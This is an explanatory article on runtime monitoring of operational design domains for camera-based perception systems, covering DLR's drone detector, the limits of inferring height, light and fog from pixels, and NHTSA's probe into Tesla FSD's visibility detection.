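# Verifying a perception system's operating conditions with sensor data beyond camera images

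## What does it mean for a perception system to be within its operating conditions?

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into information about the surroundings, such as where the runway lies, whether someone is crossing the road, or how far away the next car is. Many such systems rely on a camera and a neural network trained on example pictures. Engineers design and test each system for stated conditions, such as daylight, clear air or a certain range of heights, and the test results are little evidence of how well it performs outside them. So while the system runs, something has to check that the conditions still hold.

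In October 2022, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) flew a drone as a stand-in for an air taxi, with a downward-facing camera and a neural network to detect people on the landing site. The detector was meant for pictures taken from 20 to 50 m above the ground. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) chose this range based on the available training pictures and engineering judgment, as they explain in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. Height matters because a person seen from higher up covers fewer pixels.

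In DLR's design, the onboard software calculates the drone's height above the ground from satellite positioning and a stored terrain map, rather than from camera images. Satellite altitude is measured from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the software subtracts the map's terrain elevation at the drone's current position. If the satellite altitude were 170 m and the terrain elevation 130 m, the drone would be 40 m above the ground, a height the detector was built for.

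### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) of a system or component is the set of conditions engineers designed it to handle. The term comes from road vehicles, where the standard J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, defines it for "a given driving automation system or feature thereof". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the definition to apply to "a given AI/ML constituent", meaning the component that contains the machine-learning model. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the two definitions and points out that EASA's ODD describes one component inside a larger system, rather than the driving system or one of its features.

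For the AI-based system as a whole EASA has a separate term, the operational domain (OD). DLR's drone had both, and they differ a good deal:

| | OD (the aircraft) | ODD (the person detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

A drone cruising at 80 m is flying normally, but its detector is outside its ODD. DLR deliberately flew at 80 m, and across the whole campaign the detector performed clearly better on images taken inside the ODD than on those taken outside it.

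Sources use these terms differently. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, uses "operational domain" for the attributes of the surroundings in general (terrain, weather, traffic) and "operational design domain" (ODD) for the subset in which one particular vehicle can operate safely. In that usage, designers don't choose the operational domain. Shakeri also observes that an ODD changes whenever the sensors do, which holds in either usage. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, quantify this with a simulated car. Its camera detected a vehicle ahead at up to 204.8 m by day and 135.0 m by night. Driving at 130 km/h required a detection range of at least 150 m, so the ODD had to exclude night driving at that speed. Adding a lidar, which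 measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, raised the night range to 193.4 m, so the ODD could be wider.

EASA's definition of an ODD allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) gives the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and visibility. A monitor that checks parameters one at a time cannot enforce such a limit. For example, one of the paper's toy ODDs has two non-negative parameters whose sum is at most 2. Each parameter can be as high as 2, so the point (1.5, 1.5) passes both separate range checks, but it lies outside the ODD because its sum is 3.

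Christensen and colleagues doubt that experts can write down all such dependencies in advance, and propose computing the boundary from recorded operating points. Each recorded point *i* gets a bell-shaped function α_i(x), which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α_i(x)), and a condition x counts as inside the ODD when α(x) reaches a set threshold. This method may well draw a better boundary than a table of ranges, but it still needs a reading for every parameter in x.

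### The monitor and its sensors

An ODD monitor checks, while the system runs, whether the conditions in the ODD hold, which it often cannot do from the image alone. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that such monitors usually combine the input image with data from additional exteroceptive or proprioceptive sensors.

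A proprioceptive sensor measures the system's own state, such as its acceleration, rotation or wheel speed. An exteroceptive sensor, such as a radar, lidar, rain sensor or light sensor, measures the surroundings. The camera is also exteroceptive, but the extra sensors measure things that it measures badly or not at all.

Satellite positioning is hard to classify as either proprioceptive or exteroceptive. It gives the system's own position, but computes it from external signals that a tall building can block. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) equates proprioceptive sensors with internal sensors and exteroceptive sensors with environment sensors, but allows both kinds to contribute to a vehicle's knowledge of its own state, so its definitions do not settle the classification.

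Nolte and colleagues also want a monitor to do more than report whether the system is inside its ODD. Almost anything can happen in open traffic, so nobody can be certain that the ODD's limits are set correctly. They conclude that the system must be able to assess how close it is to a limit and how likely it is to cross that limit.

### Limits on the vehicle and limits on the picture

Engineers can define an ODD by the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, such as height, speed and weather, or by properties of the image, such as a permitted range of brightness or contrast. Cappi and colleagues tried to translate the first kind of definition into the second for vision-based landing, where a network has to find the runway in images from an aircraft's nose camera.

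The system-level definition began with a "generic landing approach cone", a set of allowed aircraft positions and attitudes (orientations given as roll, pitch and yaw). The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point on the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its roll and yaw must be within 10 degrees either way, and its nose must be between level and 8 degrees down.

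These limits translate fairly well into limits on the image. Two standard matrices, one for the camera's position and attitude and one for its optics, project the corners of the runway onto the image, so a range of flight positions becomes a range of places where the runway can appear. Weather is much harder to translate. A requirement to work "in the presence of mist" has to become ranges of contrast and brightness, and Cappi and colleagues insist that this translation needs its own rationale. They first defined the image-level ODD as the set of all images that could be seen during a landing on a very large set of runways, a definition they call "unexploitable".

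*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains why this difficulty will persist. People describe an ODD in terms such as weather, road features and traffic participants, but the network receives pixels. The possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so nobody can specify an ODD in detail at that level. Engineers can set limits on a few summary quantities, but there is no reason to expect these limits to match the limits on height and weather. For example, a drone at 80 m over an airfield can produce an image of ordinary brightness.

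Conversely, images can be poor even when a flight is within the detector's ODD. For the last flight of its campaign, DLR put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, all within the ODD, but the images were blurred. An altimeter can't detect the tape. A limit on the amount of edges in the image would have revealed the problem, but limits on brightness, saturation or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) would not, because these were much the same as on the other flights.

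### Intended conditions, familiar inputs, correct answers

The taped lens shows that "within the ODD" is a narrower claim than it sounds. People easily confuse it with two others, and Dario and colleagues build their whole framework on keeping them apart:

- ODD: are these the conditions for which engineers designed the system?
- Out-of-distribution (OOD): is this input unlike the data on which the model was trained?
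- Out-of-model-scope (OMS): does this particular model give a wrong answer on this input?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the differences with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data do not cover it properly if only a handful of pictures contain it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers tuned the training. In all three cases, an observer at the roadside would see only that the detector missed a sign, but the first calls for keeping the car out of China, the second for collecting more pictures, and the third for retraining the model.

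The idea of out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). An input x is in a model's scope if the model's answer f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x), and out of scope otherwise. Replacing the network can therefore change the scope, but it doesn't change which inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), because that depends on the training data.

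Their brightness experiment shows that an input can be OOD and still within the model's scope. They brightened the test pictures for a small-photograph classifier in steps, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. At the brightest setting, far from anything in the training set, the network still recognized a cat, yet it misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog. The cat picture was therefore OOD but within the model's scope, while the frog picture was in distribution but outside that scope. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs would have rejected the cat picture and accepted the frog picture.

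Guérin and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch and stop using unfamiliarity as a substitute for error. They have a point about the definition, because at the first step of brightening the network was still right four times out of five, and nobody can say whether those pictures count as OOD. But applying the definition of OMS requires the true answer, and a drone that had the true answer would not need a detector. A monitor in flight can only look for signs of error, and Dario and colleagues keep all three kinds of monitor because each catches some errors that the others miss. EASA likewise asks for monitoring of both ODD and OOD in its guidance.

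The ODD also doesn't always match the training data. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training pictures in LARD, a public set of runway images that Cappi and colleagues had used to illustrate their method, against the approach cone, and found that 7,868 (about 64%) lay inside it. They removed the pictures outside it before training, because many out-of-ODD approaches would otherwise have resembled the training data. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) treats the same mismatch as something to design against. If the specified domain excludes snow, for example, an OOD detector must not accept snowy pictures. Developers have to verify this separately, because a picture can resemble the training data and still fall outside the ODD.

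The meanings of these terms are not yet settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for an input whose relevant features are missing from the network's internal representation, which is a different test from whether the network's answer is wrong.

### Attributes that nobody measures

Shakeri's formal version of an ODD shows what a monitor does with a condition it has no information about. In the example, a vehicle may operate only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. Each condition is a statement about one attribute, and the specification is their conjunction, S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ S₃. The monitor fills in the current values and computes whether the conjunction is true or false.

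If the motorway fills with smoke, the monitor still returns true, however thick the smoke is. No statement mentions smoke, and the vehicle may have no sensor for it. For such cases, Shakeri adopts what he calls the "permissive assumption", under which an attribute that the system ignores counts as allowed at every value.

That is harmless if the engineers left smoke out because their sensors work in it, a possibility Shakeri mentions, but dangerous if nobody thought of it, and the monitor's output is the same in both cases. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can list every relevant property of an open world. They cite electric scooters, which developers did not foresee and which are missing from many datasets. Under the permissive assumption, an ODD written before scooters appeared allows any number of them.

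This can happen when the specification omits an attribute or the sensor. The sensor omission is harder to spot because the document looks complete.

Dario and colleagues' written ODD for runway detection requires clear daylight and no fog or rain. LARD records each picture's position and attitude but no weather, so their monitor checks only the approach cone. When they added artificial fog to the test pictures, the position data stayed the same, so the monitor's output could not change and it allowed fog that the written ODD excludes.

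DLR's drone has the same gap, because its ODD monitor doesn't check for the daylight and good weather that its OD requires. The monitor checks height, speed, camera angle and whether the drone is inside its permitted area.

A stricter rule would treat every unmeasured attribute in the specification as a violation. Under that rule, the runway detector could never operate, because its monitor has no weather reading, even on clear days. The monitor would need to get that reading from the camera image or another sensor.

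## Why can pixels alone not confirm geometry, lighting or weather?

A monitor that lacks readings of geometry, lighting or weather must infer them from the camera image. Each pixel records how much light reached one spot on the sensor, which depends on the surface in view, its distance, the daylight, the air in between and the camera's settings. Different combinations of these factors can produce the same pixels, and some may be inside the ODD while others are outside it.

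### Geometry

Engineers usually describe a camera with the pinhole model. A point that lies X to the side of the camera's axis, Y above it and Z in front of the camera appears in the image at

(x, y) = (fX/Z, fY/Z),

where f is the focal length, here in pixels. If every length in the scene grows by a factor k, the point moves to (kX, kY, kZ). The k cancels, and the point stays where it was in the image. A perfect scale model would therefore give the same picture as the real scene.

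In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 m wide at a distance of 3 km is 2,000 × 45/3,000 = 30 pixels wide. A runway 30 m wide at 2 km is also 30 pixels wide. The approach cone for runway detection ends at 3 nautical miles, or about 5.6 km. At twice the original distances, both runways are 15 pixels wide, but an aircraft 6 km from the wider runway is outside the ODD and one 4 km from the narrower runway is inside it.

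The focal length adds a second ambiguity. *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) shows that if f and Z both grow by the same factor while X and Y stay the same, the image doesn't change. This ambiguity matters less in practice, because engineers can calibrate a fixed lens once and store the result.

To resolve the ambiguity of scale, the monitor needs at least one real length, which could come from an object of known size. Runway markings follow a standard, and the aiming point lies 300 m beyond the start of the runway, so software that finds both can work out the distance. This works only if the software identifies the markings correctly and the airport painted them in the right place. Scale is harder to resolve for DLR's drone, because people may be the only objects of roughly known size on its landing site. A height check based on people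 would depend on the detector it is supposed to check.

Stereo cameras provide a different known length, the gap B between the two lenses. A point appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the shift is fB/Z pixels. With the same focal length and a gap of 10 cm, ground 50 m below a drone shifts by 4 pixels. If the software misjudges that shift by up to half a pixel, it computes a height between 44 and 57 m, which is too imprecise to confirm which side of a 50 m ODD limit the drone is on. At 80 m, the same error gives a height between 67 and 100 m. Stereo also requires that bending or vibration hasn't misaligned the cameras since calibration, and that the ground has enough texture for the software to match points.

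A single moving camera can serve as both lenses, with B as the distance it travels between two images. But that distance can't be determined from the images either, because the video would be identical if the scene were twice as large and the drone flew twice as fast. Wheel speed or satellite positioning can supply the missing distance. An inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, can do so only while the velocity changes, because its accelerometers give the same readings in steady flight at 5 m/s as at 10 m/s. *Scalix* (2026), which presents a single-camera mapping system, gives this limitation as a reason for wanting other sources of scale.

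Distance is easier to estimate from a car, because the camera sits at a fixed height H above the road. For a level camera over flat ground, a point on the road that appears v pixels below the horizon is fH/v away, where f is the focal length in pixels. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds this standard result into a detector. With f = 2000 pixels and H = 1.5 m, a point 100 pixels below the horizon is 30 m away. A drone can't use the formula to check its height, because the formula needs H as an input.

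### Lighting

A pixel's brightness also depends on a product. Until the sensor saturates, its signal is proportional to the scene's light multiplied by the exposure time and the gain (the amplification of the signal, which photographers set as ISO), and divided by the square of the lens's f-number. *DiffPhysCam* (Chen, Batagoda and Negrut, 2025) uses this relation, without the gain, to simulate cameras. Software then usually applies a curve to the signal, but the curve can't restore the separate factors. Halving the light and doubling the exposure time therefore leaves the pixel value unchanged, as Debevec and Malik stated in *Recovering High Dynamic Range Radiance Maps from Photographs* (1997).

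Automatic exposure adjusts the camera's settings until the picture's average brightness reaches a target. *Personalized Exposure Control Using Adaptive Metering and Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the rule as LS/K = N²/t, where L is the average brightness of the scene, S the ISO setting, N the f-number, t the exposure time and K a constant. When L falls, the camera raises S or t, so the picture comes out about as bright as before.

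According to *Seeing into Darkness* (2016), bright sun gives about 100,000 lux (the unit of illumination) and an overcast sky about 1,000. A camera with a fixed f-number could handle the two like this:

| | Bright sun | Overcast |
|---|---|---|
| Illumination | 100,000 lux | 1,000 lux |
| Exposure time | 1/5,000 s | 1/500 s |
| Gain | 1 | 10 |
| Product | 20 | 20 |

A gray landing pad has the same pixel value in both pictures even though the light differs a hundredfold, so a limit on image brightness would not distinguish them.

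The images still differ in noise and motion blur. Under the overcast sky the sensor collects a tenth as much light, so random variation in the photon count is about three times as large relative to the signal. A drone flying at 10 m/s moves 2 mm during the shorter exposure and 2 cm during the longer one. From 20 m up, one pixel covers 1 cm of ground, so the blur increases from a fifth of a pixel to two pixels. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) describes the same trade-off in dim light, where long exposures cause motion blur and high gain causes noise.

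A monitor could look for these traces, but vibration or faster flight also blurs the picture, and noise-removal software hides the grain. Hard shadows are a good sign of sunshine, but they appear only if something on the ground casts them.

The camera's log of its own settings is much more useful. *Estimating Solar Irradiance Using Sky Imagers* (2019) computes the brightness of the sky from pixel values and the logged exposure time, f-number and ISO. This works because cameras follow the product rule closely. *Natural images from the birthplace of the human eye* (2011) reports that, in tests, one camera's response was proportional to exposure time and ISO, and inversely proportional to the square of the f-number, across most of its range.

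The camera's exposure log comes from the exposure controller, not the pixels, so a monitor that uses it is already using sensor data beyond the image. The monitor also needs a calibration constant to convert pixel values and exposure settings into physical units of light. Debevec and Malik had only pictures and exposure times, so they could recover the light in a scene only up to an unknown factor. Even with that constant, the monitor measures the light that surfaces reflect, so snow under cloud can give the same reading as dark asphalt under a brighter sky.

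### Weather

Fog scatters some of an object's light away from the camera and scatters daylight towards it. The usual model, as *Advanced Multiple Linear Regression Based Dark Channel Prior Applied on Dehazing Image* (2021) sets it out, is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

I is the brightness the camera records, J is the brightness the surface would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of the haze. The transmission t is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera. It decreases as the distance d increases, and decreases faster when the scattering coefficient β is larger, as in dense fog.

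Suppose the atmospheric light has brightness A = 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If a dark surface has brightness J = 0.2 and the fog transmits half of its light to the camera (t = 0.5), the pixel value is I = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. A mid-gray surface with J = 0.5 in clear air also gives 0.5.

Even a known distance to the surface, say 100 m, is not enough to determine the fog's density. The monitor can use the distance to convert t into β, but it can't determine t without J. A black surface would need t = 0.375 to appear at 0.5, the mid-gray one would need t = 1, and every value in between fits some shade of gray. If visibility means the distance over which contrast falls to 5%, the monitor can conclude only that visibility is at least about 305 m.

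Estimating fog from a camera image requires an assumption about the scene, such as a known contrast between two surfaces. The recorded brightness of a surface is I = tJ + (1 − t)A, where J is its brightness in clear air, t is the fraction of its light that reaches the camera, and A is the brightness of the scattered light. Suppose white paint and asphalt at the same distance have clear-air brightnesses of 0.7 and 0.1. Subtracting one equation from the other removes A and leaves I₁ − I₂ = t(J₁ − J₂). If the camera records a difference of 0.3 instead of the clear-air difference of 0.6, then t = 0.5. At 100 m, that means β, the rate at which the air attenuates light, is 0.0069 per meter and visibility is about 430 m. However, if traffic has worn the paint down to a brightness of 0.4, the difference is 0.3 even in perfectly clear air, and the monitor reports fog that isn't there.

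A monitor that compares two identical markings at different distances doesn't need to know how bright the paint is. The ratio of their contrasts is exp(−βΔd), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and Δd is the difference in distance. However, both markings must be equally worn, and the monitor needs Δd in meters, which the image alone can't provide. If every distance doubles and β halves, βd stays the same and so does every pixel, so the image can't distinguish thin fog over a large scene from dense fog over a small one.

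The model assumes that β is the same for all colors and throughout the picture. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016) explains that the first assumption holds if the particles are larger than the wavelength of light, which is a fair assumption for fog, and the second holds if the particles are evenly spread. A fog bank across half the runway breaks the second assumption. *O-HAZE* (2018) calls removing haze from a single image mathematically ill-posed, because the damage differs from pixel to pixel and depends on distances that the image doesn't contain.

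### The lens

So far we have assumed a clean, focused lens. A thin, even film of dirt or water also blocks some light and scatters other light into the picture, so roughly the same equation describes it, except that t now depends on the film instead of distance. Images from a forward-looking camera can help distinguish the two, because fog fades distant objects more than near ones, while a film fades both equally. But when a drone looks straight down at flat ground, everything is about equally far away, so fog with t = 0.5 and a film with t = 0.5 give the same picture.

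Video can help distinguish some kinds of dirt from weather, because a speck stays at the same pixels while the scene moves past. This doesn't work for an even film of dirt, which has no distinct mark to track.

Defocus is similarly hard to place. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, a point at distance d spreads into a disc whose diameter in pixels is

D = f²|d − U| / (N·C·d·(U − f)),

apart from a calibration factor. Here f is the focal length as a physical length, U the distance at which the lens is in focus, N the f-number and C the width of a pixel. Suppose a knock leaves an 8 mm lens focused at 1 m, with N = 2 and pixels 4 micrometers wide. The ground then blurs over 7.9 pixels from a height of 40 m and 8.0 pixels from 80 m. The blur barely changes with height, and the soft edges could equally be the work of mist or a wet lens cover.

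Dario and colleagues face the same overlap in their runway tests. They degrade the pictures in five ways (brightness, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog and noise), each at three strengths, to represent both outside conditions and hardware problems. This is reasonable for testing the detector, which gets the same bad input either way. It is less satisfactory for the pilot or operator, because an aircraft can fly out of fog, but a dirty lens spoils every later picture until somebody cleans it.

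### Conditions that leave little or no trace

Some conditions hardly affect the image. Cappi and colleagues list temperature (for example, −5 °C to 40 °C), wind and runway roughness among the conditions a system-level ODD may have to cover. On a clear day, a dry runway at −5 °C can look just like one at 5 °C. The camera may capture a windsock or frost, but a monitor can't rely on either being in view.

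Road grip is probably the most troublesome case for cars. A thin layer of clear ice can look like a wet patch, and grip also depends on the tires, which even a better forward-facing camera wouldn't capture.

### Common-cause failure

Even when the pixels contain enough information to confirm the conditions, a check that uses the same pixels as the detector can fail along with it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables both a function and the check on it. For example, a low sun can wash out the part of the image that contains the runway, so the detector misses the runway and a check that calculates distance from the runway's markings also fails.

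A check adds less protection when it fails for the same reason as the detector. If a detector fails on 1 picture in 100 and a check independently misses 1 in 100 of those failures, both fail on 1 picture in 10,000. But if the same glare causes both failures, the rate may be close to 1 in 100.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, found some evidence that networks that estimate distances from a single image tend to fail on the same pictures. They gave 4,406 everyday pictures to 11 such networks and counted a failure when fewer than half of the pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Because some scenes are harder than others, they also shuffled each network's failures among the pictures of the same scene for comparison. In the two picture sets with the most shared failures, the correlation between networks was 0.23 and 0.24, and it fell to about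 0 after shuffling. The pictures on which networks failed together often showed an empty table.

Because the correlation is only 0.24, a second network would catch some of the first one's errors. Always picking the best of the 18 answers to each picture (some networks ran both with and without the camera's calibration data) would have led to failure on only 0.2% of the pictures, but picking the best answer requires knowing the true distance. Some of the overlap in failures may arise because some networks share parts of their design, though in the set of tabletop scenes nearly all the shared failures remained when Jiang and colleagues grouped related networks together.

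A network's own estimate of its uncertainty is an even less independent check. Abrecht and colleagues point out that this estimate also comes from a network and is subject to the same errors on unfamiliar data. Its calibration, the match between confidence and actual accuracy, gets worse on inputs unlike the training data.

Image-based checks are still useful, but they work best on faults that make the image look bad, such as DLR's taped lens. They are much weaker when the image looks fine but the operating condition is wrong.

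### Estimates from context

People routinely judge height, light and fog from photographs, and networks can learn to do it. The alternative worlds in the examples above are possible, but many, such as a half-size city, are rare. Cars, trees and doorways in a picture are clues to its scale, and hard shadows or a washed-out horizon are clues to the light and the weather. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, accept that scenes of different sizes can produce identical images, and explain that modern networks resolve the ambiguity by learning such clues statistically from large datasets.

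Context in a picture often lets a network estimate scale well enough for everyday scenes. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the best network failed on 7.7% of pictures, and putting objects on an empty table reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 networks. But in 78.8% of the failures, the network had the shape of the scene right and only its overall size wrong, and the pinhole formula leaves size undetermined. For example, Jiang and colleagues note that a blank wall may be 1 m or 5 m away.

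A learned height estimate is right if the link between appearance and height in the training images also holds in the current scene, while DLR's independent height calculation relies on undisturbed satellite signals and a correct terrain map. Either can be wrong. But an unusual-looking field may mislead both the person detector and a height estimate from the same image, whereas it has no effect on satellite signals.

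A network can learn a crude rule for estimating distance from an image. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) examined one network trained on driving pictures and found that it estimated distance mainly from an object's vertical position in the image, and relied less on the object's apparent size. This works reasonably well on a road, where nearer objects usually appear lower, but the network over- or underestimated distances when the camera's pitch changed. This was a single older network, but *Camera Pose Matters* (2020) describes the general problem that training pictures often come from cameras held nearly level, while cameras in use may tilt. It suggests taking the pitch from an IMU.

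Kumar and colleagues analyzed how the same rule affects distance estimates when the camera is higher than in training. Raising the camera by ΔH moves an object at distance z down the image by fΔH/z pixels, so a network that treats lower objects as nearer places it too close. In simulation, with the camera raised 0.76 m, about the height difference between a car and a truck, a detector placed objects 0.63 m too close on average, and its detection score fell from 76 to 41 out of 100. Part of their remedy is to give the system the true camera height, which comes from a source other than the image.

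Street art produces a similar error without any change to the camera. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) collects 468 photographs of flat paintings that look three-dimensional, about 40% of them on pedestrian walkways, to test whether learned expectations override the real geometry. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that such illusions caused errors in leading stereo and multi-view methods as well as single-camera ones. A second camera therefore does not guarantee an independent check if a trained network interprets its images.

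The patterns a network learns from images are least reliable near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), where the monitor most depends on them. Developers collect training images to cover the ODD, so examples often become scarce near its limits and absent beyond them. The monitor has to be accurate on both sides of a limit, but outside the ODD the network tends to misclassify unusual conditions as the ordinary ones in its training data.

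Networks that estimate distance from aerial pictures can be badly wrong. *AerialMetric* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that had learned mostly from street and indoor scenes. In one example, two points were 185 m and 219 m from the drone, and one network put both at about 2 m. The more robust networks became sharply less accurate between 80 m and 120 m. In *OrthoTrack* (2026), which covers heights from 26 to 1,145 m, the best network's distances were wrong by 30% on average. A 30% underestimate would turn a true height of 60 m into 42 m, well within the limits of DLR's detector. Correcting the overall scale of each picture reduced the error to 1.4%, so one reliable length from another sensor could remove most of it.

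Better training also helps greatly. Song and colleagues retrained one of the networks on aerial pictures, and the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance rose from 5.1% to 89.3% in city scenes. After retraining, accuracy stayed above 80% at both 80 m and 120 m. A developer can do the same for any limit by collecting training pictures from well beyond it, so poor performance near the limit is not inevitable.

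Retraining a network to estimate distance from images takes a lot of data, and the results are still coarse. Estimates count as correct if they are within a factor of 1.25 of the true value, so 48 m is accepted for 60 m, an error that would put a drone on the wrong side of a 50 m limit. Over farmland, where crops repeat and few objects indicate scale, the retrained network reached only 54% without the camera's calibration data. Song and colleagues also say that their images include little extreme weather, so a developer would need more data to cover height and fog together. All the training images need true distances, and for the real aerial scenes these relied on satellite positioning and, in some cases, lidar.

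## Can a camera-only system judge its own visibility?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows how software that checks a camera's visibility performs on public roads. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It perceives the road only through cameras, an approach Tesla (2025) described to investors as "a camera-only architecture". When glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view, software known as "degradation detection" should identify the problem and alert the driver.

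This is in effect an ODD monitor for one condition, visibility, and as far as the public documents show, it works from the camera images. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating since October 2024 whether it monitors visibility adequately. The agency alleges a defect but has not established one.

### From four crashes to nine

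NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, to find out whether the "engineering controls" in Tesla's FSD reacted appropriately to reduced visibility. Four crash reports from Tesla prompted the evaluation. Manufacturers must file such reports with NHTSA for certain crashes involving driver assistance. In each case, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a Tesla with FSD engaged crashed after entering an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or something similar reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian.

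On March 18, 2026, NHTSA closed that evaluation and upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering more vehicles. Malay Mail describes this step as necessary before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA's closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), alleges more specifically that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

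| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 | 9 |
| Injury incidents | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |

Press reports differ on the number of injuries. Malay Mail reports two injury crashes besides the fatal one, while Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports one injury. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injured person, perhaps because the agency now also counts the fatal crash as an injury incident.

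Tesla's cars used to carry a forward radar. When the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed degradation detection and sent it to cars as a software update. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and started work on an improved detector the next day. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the improved version or which cars had it.

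In the crashes that the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If these accounts are right, the system failed both to detect vehicles and to recognize that its cameras were impaired, as expected when both functions depend on the same images.

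A perception system can report no vehicle ahead either because the road is empty or because dust hides a truck. To tell these cases apart, a monitor needs another sign of how far the camera can see, such as whether lane markings at a known distance are visible. Glare makes this harder because it can wash out one part of the image while leaving lane markings elsewhere clear.

Tesla's own analysis found that the improved detector "may have affected" three of the nine incidents, had the cars been running it. This doesn't mean it would have prevented three crashes, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts in time. But three out of nine is not the detector's success rate either. Crashes enter the investigation partly because the old detector did badly, so the count omits cases the old detector handled well. The figure also excludes false alarms, and judging a detector requires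 knowing how often it raises them.

NHTSA remains concerned about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so the true number may be higher.

### How early an alert has to come

A correct alert can be useless if it comes late. At 108 km/h, a car covers 30 m every second. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the car travels 45 m during the reaction and v²/2a = 75 m while braking, so it needs 120 m to stop.

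If dust limits the view to 60 m, a stopped truck becomes visible when the car is already 60 m too close to stop. The alert must come at least two seconds before that, and the car travels another 30 m for every second of processing time. The car could instead slow to about 70 km/h, which would let it stop within 60 m. Either way, the monitor has to react to the dust, because waiting for a sign that the detector has missed something takes too long.

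FSD requires drivers to pay attention, and an attentive driver can also see the dust and may notice fog before any software does. But a low sun can dazzle a camera while a sun visor shields the driver's eyes, and a driver who sees the road clearly has little reason to suspect that the camera's view is impaired. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD.

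### The July 2026 request

The letter contains 24 numbered requests. Several would supply what an outsider needs to judge a visibility monitor:

- how long the system takes from the moment an obscurity comes into view until it recognizes the condition, and how long until it alerts the driver or disengages;
- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density at which Tesla measured this;
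- which conditions the system cannot recognize at all;
- how many correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct all-clears its visibility detectors produced, and at what threshold;
- how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data for training and testing these detectors.

The detection distances would be part of an ODD, and NHTSA says it wants them to illustrate the system's "operating envelope". Tesla has not publicly stated such a limit. NHTSA lists posts in which Tesla wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions" and can drive in whiteouts, and asks whether these posts are accurate. Without a stated visibility limit, nobody can say when the monitor should raise an alert.

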